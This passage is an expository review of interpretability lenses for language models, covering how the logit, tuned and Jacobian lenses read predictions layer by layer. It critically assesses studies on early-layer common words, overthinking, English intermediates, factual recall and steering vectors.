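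The review, which Anthropic invited, is more favourable. Its replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and 25 prompts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their states were unusually large. The review reports reproducing several of the paper's findings and finding a new one. After an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line", followed by a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does it mean", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". When the text made the context clear, the Chinese tokens were much rarer and the genre appeared earlier. Suppressing the directions for the Chinese tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. The review calls this preliminary, partly because suppressing directions can damage a model in ways unrelated to their meaning.

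The paper concludes that the lens is better for generating hypotheses about what a model is doing than for confirming them. It predicts that the lens will both miss concepts and produce false positives, since many concepts have no token of their own and the averaged derivatives are noisy. It also predicts that this noise will matter more for interventions than for reading, because adding or removing a direction also adds or removes its errors.

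A commenter on the review used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a specially prepared model was silently following a hint. The lens readings scored 0.746 on new data, and a simple word-count method scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the commenter had required in advance. On control texts with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls that chance and takes it as a sign that the lens doesn't invent hidden behaviour, but if chance on this scale is 0.5, the whole interval is above chance.

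## How an answer takes shape from layer to layer

A prediction trajectory is the sequence of token distributions that a lens reads from successive layers. In a study released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, Gupta and colleagues recorded trajectories for four open models: GPT2-XL (the largest GPT-2), Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used tuned lenses that the method's developers had already trained. They call the pattern "guess-then-refine" because the top tokens in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. nostalgebraist had described something similar in 2020 but hadn't measured how often the early guesses change.

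### Common words first

The team cut paragraphs of English Wikipedia at random points, gave each model the text before the cut, and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. They also counted how often each token occurs in Wikipedia and divided the vocabulary into four groups:

| Group | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| 10 most frequent tokens | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
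| All others | 35–40% |

The ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top readings at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent rose from about 10% of the readings at the first layer to several times that share by the last.

Gupta and colleagues measure a flip rate, the share of a layer's top tokens that differ from the model's final prediction. For example, if the lens's top token at layer 1 after "The capital of France is" is "the" and the model's final prediction is "Paris", that counts as a flip. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of the first-layer top tokens that belonged to the most frequent group of tokens flipped, as did nearly all of those from the rarest group.

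The 20% that don't flip needn't reflect any understanding of the text. A lens that showed "the" at every position would still match the model's final prediction whenever that prediction was "the". Comparing the first layer's flip rate with that of a constant guess would show whether the layer does any better.

The final token can also rank near the top of a lens's predictions when the flip rate is high. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained affine lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and counted how often the final token was among a lens's top $k$. In its two 32-billion-parameter examples, the trained lens recovered the token early, while the logit lens almost never did until the last phase. The paper concludes that the predictive information is present from the earliest layers, in directions that don't align with the unembedding. As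 with any trained map, some of that prediction may come from the lens itself.

### Does the translator supply the common words?

The logit lens shows nearly the opposite pattern, with tokens from the rarest group dominating its early readings. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. That seems right, because a lens that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would land outside the top 1,000 98% of the time. But if the common words appear only after training a translator, the translator itself might be introducing them, and the team ran several checks for this.

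A check similar to the measurement of bias compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the model's output. The two averages matched closely even in early layers, so the tuned lens doesn't inflate the probability of frequent tokens. The logit lens gave those tokens far too little probability.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because a translator that learned only the model's average distribution would match the model's averages perfectly without using any information from the state. Its top token at every position would be the one with the highest average probability, such as "the". Common words could therefore rank first because the early states add little to the translator's learned constant.

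The team also argues that if training biased the translators toward common words, the bias should appear at all depths, because every translator has the same training objective, yet common words dominate only in the early layers. This rules out an objective that favours common words regardless of the input, but a translator could still learn to fall back on common words when the state is uninformative, and that effect would also fade as the states became more informative.

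The most direct check was to retrain the translators with the influence of "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top reading in early layers. This is a little puzzling, because if a token's term in the loss is scaled down to a thousandth at every position, the best translator gives that token roughly a thousandth of its normal probability, so it should almost never rank first. A likely explanation is that the change mostly made training skip the positions where "the" was the main target, so the translator still learned about it from all the others. If so, the test was much milder than the factor of 1,000 suggests. It also covered only one token, while the other nine in its group kept their full weight.

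Together, the checks make it credible that a frequent word is usually the best prediction an affine map can extract from the first layers. They don't establish that the model itself makes that prediction. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic found the tuned lens's advantage in early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from the learned constant, though that was a different model with different translators. The paper's explanation, that common words are the best guess without context, would apply equally well to the translator.

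### Multiple-choice questions in two phases

The evidence is better for questions with a fixed set of answers, because the team could compare the lens with an intervention on them. They used four tasks: MMLU, which consists of exam questions with options A to D; SST, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative"; and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. Each prompt contained four worked examples before the question. The team tracked the average rank of each option across the layers.

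In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options reach the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network. After that, the leading option keeps changing on MMLU, with some preference for A in the middle layers, while on SST "positive" stays ahead on average until the last layer. The other models show similar preferences, which are extreme in GPT2-XL.

Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model collecting the options first and reasoning about them afterwards. But average ranks can't show when the model settles on an answer to a particular question. Suppose half the answers are "positive" and half "negative", and the model already ranks the answer to each question first and the other label second. Both labels would then have an average rank of 1.5, the same as if their order were random. The worked examples also list the permitted answers, so collecting the options may require little more than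 copying the format.

The team ran the model on an SST question and saved the hidden state at the position from which it generates the answer. They then ran an MMLU question, replaced the state at the corresponding position and layer with the saved one, and recorded whether the model answered with an MMLU option, an SST option or something else. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was beyond a transition in the middle of the network. The experiment uses no lens, so a fault in the translators can't explain the result.

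The team also used the tuned lens to locate the transition, which they defined as the earliest layer where the top-ranked tokens are exactly the valid options (the top four for MMLU, the top two for SST). On average, this layer matched the patching result in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" often ranked among the top two for SST although it wasn't an option, and one of the top four for MMLU was sometimes a lowercase letter. The complete set of options therefore appeared later in the lens than the patching result suggested. The mismatch seems to come more from the strict definition than from the lens.

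The late patches are more informative because they show that the state at the last position already determines what kind of answer the model will give, and that the remaining layers don't overwrite it with information from the MMLU prompt. An early patch might have little effect under almost any explanation. If both prompts end with the same word, the two states may be nearly identical at that stage, and attention can still bring in the letters over many later layers.

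Neither result shows whether the model is still choosing an answer in the second half. The experiment counts "positive" and "negative" as the same outcome, so the curve would look the same even if the SST state already contained the final choice at the transition. Testing this would require patching between two questions from the same task that have different answers.

### Names, function words and rare words

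For factual recall, Gupta and colleagues took questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, and grouped them by whether the answer takes one, two or three tokens. "The Statue of Liberty is located in", for example, should lead to "New York City". They kept only the tokens that the model got right and recorded the earliest layer at which each one reached the top rank. These are the averages for the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B:

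| Token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Single-token answer | about 15 |
| First of three | about 27 |
| Second of three | about 20 |
| Third of three | about 12 |

In Llama3-8B, single-token answers appear around layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. The later tokens of a longer answer are easy to explain. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is a likely continuation even for a model that has no stored fact about the statue.

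It's less clear why the first token of a long answer should take more layers than a complete short answer. The team suggests that the model may have to anticipate the rest of the name. Or the long answers may be less familiar to the model, if tokenizers split rarer names into more pieces. When the model answered wrongly, the first tokens of long answers no longer needed more layers than single-token answers, though second and third tokens still appeared at earlier layers than first ones. The team used another model, Gemini 2.5, to judge where a wrong answer ended. They speculate that wrong answers take less effort to retrieve.

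The groups don't contain the same facts either. For Pythia-6.9B, the averages for three-token answers cover 409 prompts for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. This difference probably doesn't create the effect, because the model got fewer first tokens right, and the ones it got right are presumably easier cases, which should make first tokens appear earlier.

On ordinary text, predicted determiners such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

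If a lens shows "the" by default at most positions in the first layers, it will match the model's final prediction from the start wherever that prediction is "the", even though the model may still need twenty more layers to rule out a noun. The team obtained similar results when they recorded the last time a token reached the top rank instead of the first, but a default that stays on top through the final layer would give the same early layer under both measures.

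Evidence from another lens suggests that the difference isn't only a default. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the logit lens, which tends to underrate common words in early layers, and still found that frequent tokens converge to the final prediction earlier, at relative depths of 0.61 to 0.72, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 for infrequent ones. The gap grew from about 0.06 of the depth in Pythia-70M to about 0.29 in Pythia-1.4B. Infrequent tokens also converged later with the tuned lens in all five models tested. The paper could not identify the mechanism, though it found that late MLPs contributed slightly more to infrequent tokens.

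Gupta and colleagues conclude more broadly from their three case studies that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. Frequency, rather than difficulty, explains part of this pattern. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* varies difficulty more directly, using family stories that require the model to combine different numbers of relationships. It reports only limited evidence that pretrained models adjust their depth to difficulty, with some larger models needing fewer layers to reach a plausible answer on the easier stories.

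In newer models, most tokens also seem to settle late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the layer after which a token's lens prediction stays fixed. In five of six models, more than half of all tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, including 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, at 33%. Function words and punctuation make up a large part of any text, so reaching the top rank early can't usually mean that the prediction is final.

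### Correct answers that later layers lose

Later readings aren't always better than earlier ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples whose labels were all wrong in a consistent way. In a sentiment task, for example, every positive example might be labelled "negative" and vice versa. The models tend to copy the wrong labels. With 40 examples, the wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, by 28 percentage points on average compared with correct labels.

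The team used the logit lens to read the answer from every layer of 11 models. Because the lens may be biased toward one label at a given layer whatever the input, they measured calibrated accuracy. With two classes, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset, so a constant bias toward "positive" doesn't affect the score.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. It then diverged within a few layers, at layers 13 to 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two datasets. Accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones. With incorrect examples, the answer decoded after layer 16 was more accurate than the model's final answer on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

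Since the logit lens in effect deletes the later layers, the team could also delete only parts of them and see which ones do the damage. These are GPT-J's average accuracies over 14 datasets:

| Removed after layer 16 | Wrong examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Nearly all of the loss comes from attention in the late layers, as would be expected if heads there attend to the earlier examples and copy their labels. To find such heads, the team used a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals and selected the five heads that attended most strongly to labels of examples from the same class as the new input. On that dataset, these heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of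 five heads. Removing the five heads from GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, and had little effect when the examples were correct.

This is much stronger evidence than a readable word decoded from a middle layer, because deleting the later attention makes the mid-network answer the model's actual output. But the size of the effect varies between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, removing the layers after layer 32 raised accuracy with wrong examples only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error, and removing only the attention didn't help. Even in GPT-J, the best accuracy with wrong examples was well below the 65.5% it reached with correct ones. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that the model has the right answer all along and merely fails to output it.

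Halawi and colleagues tested whether the models just learn a new meaning for each label, which would make the "right" answer in the middle layers an accident of the old names. In one sentiment task, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The mid-network readings were then no better than chance, whereas with the original labels they were above it, so the ordinary meaning of the words contributes to the early answer.

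Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is too unreliable. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with wrong examples peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. This is a harder test than it may appear. The translators' training rewards them for matching the final output, which in these prompts is often wrong, and they still show more correct answers in the middle. (They were trained on general text, so they had no opportunity to learn the particular errors.)

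Earlier layers can also give more accurate readings than later ones when the prompt has no misleading examples. In the experiments with letter sequences from hidden Markov models, Balcells and colleagues also trained tuned lenses in the standard way, to match the model's own output rather than the true probabilities. The readings still came closest to the true probabilities at early-to-middle layers and moved slightly away in later ones. The team suggests that the later layers may be applying expectations from ordinary text, which usually help but are wrong for artificial sequences.

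On ordinary text, the decoded predictions typically get closer to the answer with each layer, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. When a correct answer appears in the middle layers and later disappears, the lens may still be working correctly.

### English words on the way to Chinese ones

Middle layers can also show the right answer in the wrong language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without one. The correct answer was "花". The researchers chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at each layer.

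They read all three sizes of Llama-2 with the logit lens. They avoided the tuned lens on purpose, because training it to reproduce the Chinese output would "optimize away" any English intermediate. In the 80-layer version, the readings went through three stages:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

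Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so the distributions decoded from the first half of the layers are close to uniform. Gupta and colleagues' tuned lens shows common words at these depths in Llama-2-7B. The two studies used different prompts, but the contrast illustrates how much the choice of lens affects descriptions of the early layers.

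It is tempting to conclude that Llama-2 translates the word into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues argue for something subtler, based on how much of a state the unembedding can read. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$ and there are $v$ tokens, they define the token energy $E(h)$ of a state by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v} \sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2} \sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

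The numerator measures how closely the state aligns with the tokens' vectors, and the denominator measures how closely those vectors align with each other. A state at right angles to every token vector has an energy of 0, and a typical token vector has an energy of about 1. In the largest Llama-2, the energy stays around 0.2 until layer 70, then rises to 0.3 as Chinese replaces English in the decoded output. So while "flower" is the most likely decoded word, most of the state lies in directions that hardly affect any token's score.

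The researchers propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English tokens lie closer to those concepts than Chinese tokens do. A made-up example shows how this could produce the readings. Let the first number of a state encode the concept of a flower and the second encode the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. "Flower" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "花" has (0.5, −0.87). The state (10, 0) contains the concept but no information about language, yet it scores 8 for "flower" and 5 for "花". If these are the only two candidates, English gets 95% of the probability. If late layers then add −5 to the second number, the scores become 5 and 9.35, and Chinese gets 99%. The lens would show a switch from English to Chinese even though the model never selected an English word.

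The logit lens can't distinguish this account from a real translation step, because it reads only the part of the state that aligns with tokens. The prompts were also simple word lists and fill-in-the-blank sentences. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose alongside the English one.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in natural text. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was clearly more probable. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, English text instead produced Chinese tokens in the middle layers. The language decoded from the middle layers therefore depends on the training data.

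BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, showed no leading language, and its top tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Because the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, this result is weak evidence about whether the model has a shared representation. In BLOOM's middle layers, as in those of the other models, the states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences. This comparison doesn't depend on a lens, and it suggests that BLOOM does have a shared representation.

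Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models use these directions. They took the difference between Llama-3's states for "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. The continuations became more positive, and English steering words worked about as well as words in the text's own language. In an arithmetic test, they changed a state so that the model would write "2" instead of "3" after "4=1+". When the change was strong enough, the model completed the equation correctly with "2+1" in up to about 90% of cases.

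Those steering vectors come from middle layers, so they could just as easily represent a concept shared between languages as an English word. A test on Python code used vectors tied more closely to the words themselves. Python's range function accepts either an end value alone or a start and an end. At the opening bracket of a call to range, the team added the difference between the unembedding vectors of "start" and "end", which are the directions that the logit lens reads. As they increased the strength of this addition, Llama-2 switched from the one-value form to the two-value form in up to 67% of 159 cases. The later layers thus respond to at least some of the English directions that appear in the readings, even when the output contains neither word.

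## Why early layers give no readable answer

In roughly the first third of a model, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens mostly show noise, while the tuned lens mostly shows common words. There are three possible reasons why these lenses usually don't show the answer, and each predicts different experimental results.

The hidden state may already contain the answer, but in directions that the lens doesn't decode. If so, a suitable translator should recover it, including on prompts it wasn't trained on.

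The model may also not have worked out the answer yet. In "The capital of France is", attention may not have brought any information about France to the position of "is", and then no decoder can find "Paris" in that state except by guessing. Or the information may have arrived, but no layer has retrieved the capital yet. A powerful enough decoder might then supply "Paris" even though the model hasn't retrieved it.

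An early layer's hidden state may contain information that matters for the answer but isn't a word the model will output, such as the current token's identity, its grammatical role, or an instruction like "name the capital". A ranking of vocabulary tokens represents an instruction poorly, but altering the instruction in the hidden state should change the model's output.

These explanations can all be true of the same layer. A layer's hidden state has thousands of numbers, so it could encode the instruction and still lack the answer.

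### Unfamiliar directions explain only part of it

The tuned lens can read some early states that the logit lens can't, so early states do contain more than the unembedding can read.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's perplexity tends to fall from one layer to the next. If an early state contained the whole answer in rotated form, the lens's affine translator could undo the rotation, and perplexity would be about the same at every depth. The later layers must therefore add something, which could be new information about the next token or a version of the old information that an affine map can use.

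### The best reading when the context is missing

Suppose the hidden state contains nothing about the text. The lens then has to give the same distribution $q$ every time. If $p_x$ is the model's final distribution for text $x$, training looks for the $q$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_v p_x(v) \log_2 p_x(v)\Big] - \sum_v \bar p(v) \log_2 q(v)$$

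where $\bar p(v)$ is the average of $p_x(v)$ over all texts. Only the last sum depends on $q$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_v \bar p(v) \log_2 \bar p(v)$ turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $q$. The second is zero if $q = \bar p$ and positive otherwise. The best reading of an uninformative state is therefore $\bar p$, the average of the model's final distributions.

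In the earlier two-dimensional example, one matrix could decode both the France prompt and the Italy prompt because their early states differed. Now suppose that attention hasn't yet brought in the country, so that both prompts have the same early state. No translator can tell them apart, and if the two prompts are equally common, the best it can do is this:

| Reading | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
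| Final state, France | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Final state, Italy | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Best reading of the shared early state | 50.0% | 49.1% | 0.9% |

The translator can produce this by mapping the shared state to about (2, 2), halfway between the two final states. The average divergence is then 0.87 bits. A lens that always gave the France distribution would have zero divergence for France and 5.5 bits for Italy, or about 2.8 bits on average.

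With more prompts, the average starts to favour common words. Suppose a hundred prompts each ask for the capital of a different country, and the model always gives 90% to the right capital and 10% to "the". If the early state is the same for all the prompts, the best reading gives each capital 0.9% and "the" 10%. "The" ranks first, although it isn't the model's top prediction for any prompt. This is enough to produce early readings full of frequent words, like the ones Gupta and colleagues counted.

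The same argument applies to a state with partial information, if one averages only over the texts that share that state. A state that encodes only the token "is" should be read as the average of everything the model predicts after "is". Once the state also encodes that the sentence asks for a capital, the best reading is an average over capitals. A trajectory that goes from "the" through various city names to "Paris" is thus what one would expect if information arrived gradually, and the model need never have been inclined to say "the". (An affine translator can only approximate these averages.)

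The formula also provides a check on early readings. The term $\mathbb{E}_x[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)]$ is the loss of a lens that ignores the state. If a tuned lens has nearly the same loss at some layer, the common words it outputs come almost entirely from the learned constant. The state could still contain the answer in a form that no affine map can use, so researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether the information is there.

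### How a fact reaches the last position

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced factual recall in the 48-layer GPT-2 with three runs per prompt. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the team saves every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved state at one layer and position. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that state matters.

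Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. States at the last token of the prompt became important only in the final layers. Restoring MLP outputs instead of whole states recovered up to 6.6 points at the subject's last token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

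Restoring a state at the subject would help even if it contained only the name, since later layers could still look up the city. To test for this, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the MLPs at that position frozen at their noisy values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then had no effect, while states from higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that the retrieval is largely complete above them. They propose that attention in high layers then copies the result to the last position.

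Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested how information moves from earlier positions to the last one. They used the same GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 facts that each model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" followed by "Apple". Their method, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions. It sets those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J.

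Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject. In the layers between, it has the information that the answer is an owner but not what is owned, so the best possible reading would be an average over likely owners.

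This result is the most direct evidence that early layers at the last position lack the answer, rather than encoding it in directions the lens can't read. If they already encoded "Apple", blocking the later transfer should barely lower its probability. However, "Apple" does keep some of its probability under the block. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information can also pass between positions outside the blocked window, so a minority of it may arrive early or by another route.

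The team decoded the state at the subject's last token with the logit lens and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The top tokens for "Iron Man" at GPT-2's layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

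Part of that rise could come from the logit lens working better in later layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives only an approximation, especially in early layers, but they doubt this explains the whole trend, because the share keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The attention knockouts don't depend on a lens, so the evidence for the order in which information arrives is stronger than the evidence for the list of words at the subject.

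To see when the answer appears at the last position, the researchers decoded the update that each attention layer adds there. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2, the top token of at least one attention update was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. In the attention cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was picking one fact out of many, not just forwarding the subject's most prominent word. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already paired the subject with the answer. A researcher who checked only the top word at the subject would usually have missed an answer such as "Apple", even though the model was about to extract it from there.

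A later paper, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), confirms the importance of early MLPs for factual recall in GPT and LLaMA models, but reports that disabling early attention layers also substantially reduces recall in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. A second test in the paper conflicts with this result. Cutting only the layers that appeared most influential in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the effect by 8% for attention and 84% for MLPs. According to the paper, the first test is more reliable for judging attention.

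*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) may reconcile these results. It traced four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four had the same early site at the subject's last token, where MLPs contributed most, and the same late site at the answer position, where attention contributed most. Early attention also made a secondary contribution in Qwen and in Dream, which was initialized from Qwen. Early attention in Qwen thus seems to supplement the MLPs, though the comparison covers only a few models.

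Meng and colleagues also changed a model's factual answers by editing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP, and took this as support for the idea that facts are stored there. But Geva and colleagues point to later work that changed such answers by editing layers other than the ones tracing identifies, so a successful edit doesn't establish where a fact normally comes from.

These revisions concern how the model retrieves the fact, mostly at the subject, and none of them places the answer in an early layer at the last position. But the experiments cover short statements of single facts, and most include only facts that the model gets right. They don't show when the model has the information it needs to predict a function word or an answer that takes several steps.

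### Instructions without a word of their own

Early layers contain some information that is easy to recognize, such as the input tokens that the logit lens often shows for BLOOM. An instruction about the task is harder to detect because it may not correspond to any token.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such instructions in prompts with worked examples. After a few pairs of words and their opposites, a model gives the opposite of a new word without being told to. The team extracted a vector for the task in four steps:

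1. They ran the model on many prompts for the task and averaged the output of each attention head at the last position.
2. They ran it again on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. In these runs, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
4. They selected the heads with the largest effect across all tasks and added up their average outputs.

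If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a_{lj}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $l$ on task $t$, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_{lj}^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, ten of the 448 heads were enough, and most of them were in the early-to-middle layers. Adding the vector to the last position of prompts without examples, about a third of the way through the model, raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

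The function vector that Todd and colleagues extracted for each task can't contain the answer, because it is the same for every input. The same antonym vector should lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "big" to "small". The vector's effect also dropped sharply when they added it in late layers. A vector that simply favoured an output word should still work there, but an instruction needs later layers to carry it out. When they decoded the vectors with the unembedding, they often found words from the task's range of outputs, but those words alone weren't enough to reconstruct a working vector.

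Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, asked whether such vectors work even when the logit lens finds no answer. It uses a simpler recipe. For each task and layer, Nadaf took 15 prompts with five worked examples and the same 15 questions without examples, and subtracted the average hidden states at the last position:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{with examples}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{without examples}}]$$

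Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Nadaf tried steering strengths $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5 and reported the best result over all strengths and layers. The study covers 12 tasks, each with eight wordings, and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

Steering counts as successful if average accuracy exceeds 10%. The lens counts as successful if, at its best layer, it ranks the answer in the top ten for more than 10% of the inputs. (For one task, which reverses the sentiment of a phrase, the lens only has to get the sentiment right.) The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

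| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected many cases in which the lens could read the answer but steering failed, and found only three, all in Mistral models. The paper focuses on the ten cases in which steering worked but the lens could not read the answer. The most striking is capital cities on the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88% with the best wording and averaged 66.5% over the eight wordings, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

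This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two numbers come from different runs. The lens reads the model without examples or the vector, and in those runs the base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, compared with 84% with five examples. The lens also did best at the last layer, where its reading is the model's own output. So the model had the facts but didn't retrieve them in response to the bare question, and the lens wasn't missing an answer the model was about to give.

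The paper also includes a fairer test, which reads the states after adding the vector. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's success on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%, but on the base Llama, success on capitals stayed below 8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral lead to readable answers in the middle layers, while in Llama and Gemma they redirect attention or MLPs without leaving a trace the lens can decode.

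The Llama result is hard to reconcile with successful steering, though. If the readings include the last layer, as they do in the unsteered runs, the lens should decode whatever the model is about to write. The discrepancy may come from the scoring. For capitals, steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens succeeds only if it decodes the answer's first token immediately after the prompt. If a steered model wrote a line break or an article before the answer, steering would count as a success and the lens as a failure. The paper's proposed difference between model families therefore needs a check that scores steering and the lens the same way.

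Decoding the vectors themselves avoids this problem. Even for tasks with more than 90% steering accuracy, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct outputs, depending on the model. One vector, for the task of naming a word's first letter, was partly readable. About 82% of its top tokens on the base Llama were single characters, though not the right ones for particular words. An instruction to output a letter might look like this.

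### Why the tuned lens did not help

Nadaf then tested whether a trained correction would make the answers readable. In this test, Nadaf counted 14 cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed, four more than in the paper's main comparison. The correction made the answer readable in only one of them, the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Llama, where success rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, just over the threshold.

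But these translators differ from those of Belrose and colleagues in two ways. They multiply each number in the state by its own factor and add a constant, which is equivalent to using a diagonal matrix and a bias. This can stretch and shift the state but can't rotate it, as the paper acknowledges. Nadaf also trained them to minimize the squared error in predicting the final hidden state, rather than to match the output distribution. Squared error gives the most weight to directions with high variance, which may have little to do with the answer. In four of the six models, the correction made the answers slightly harder to read on average.

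The result therefore doesn't rule out that the answers were present in rotated form. A full tuned lens probably wouldn't have helped much on the capitals either, because it is trained to match the model's output, and without the examples or the vector, that output usually wasn't the capital.

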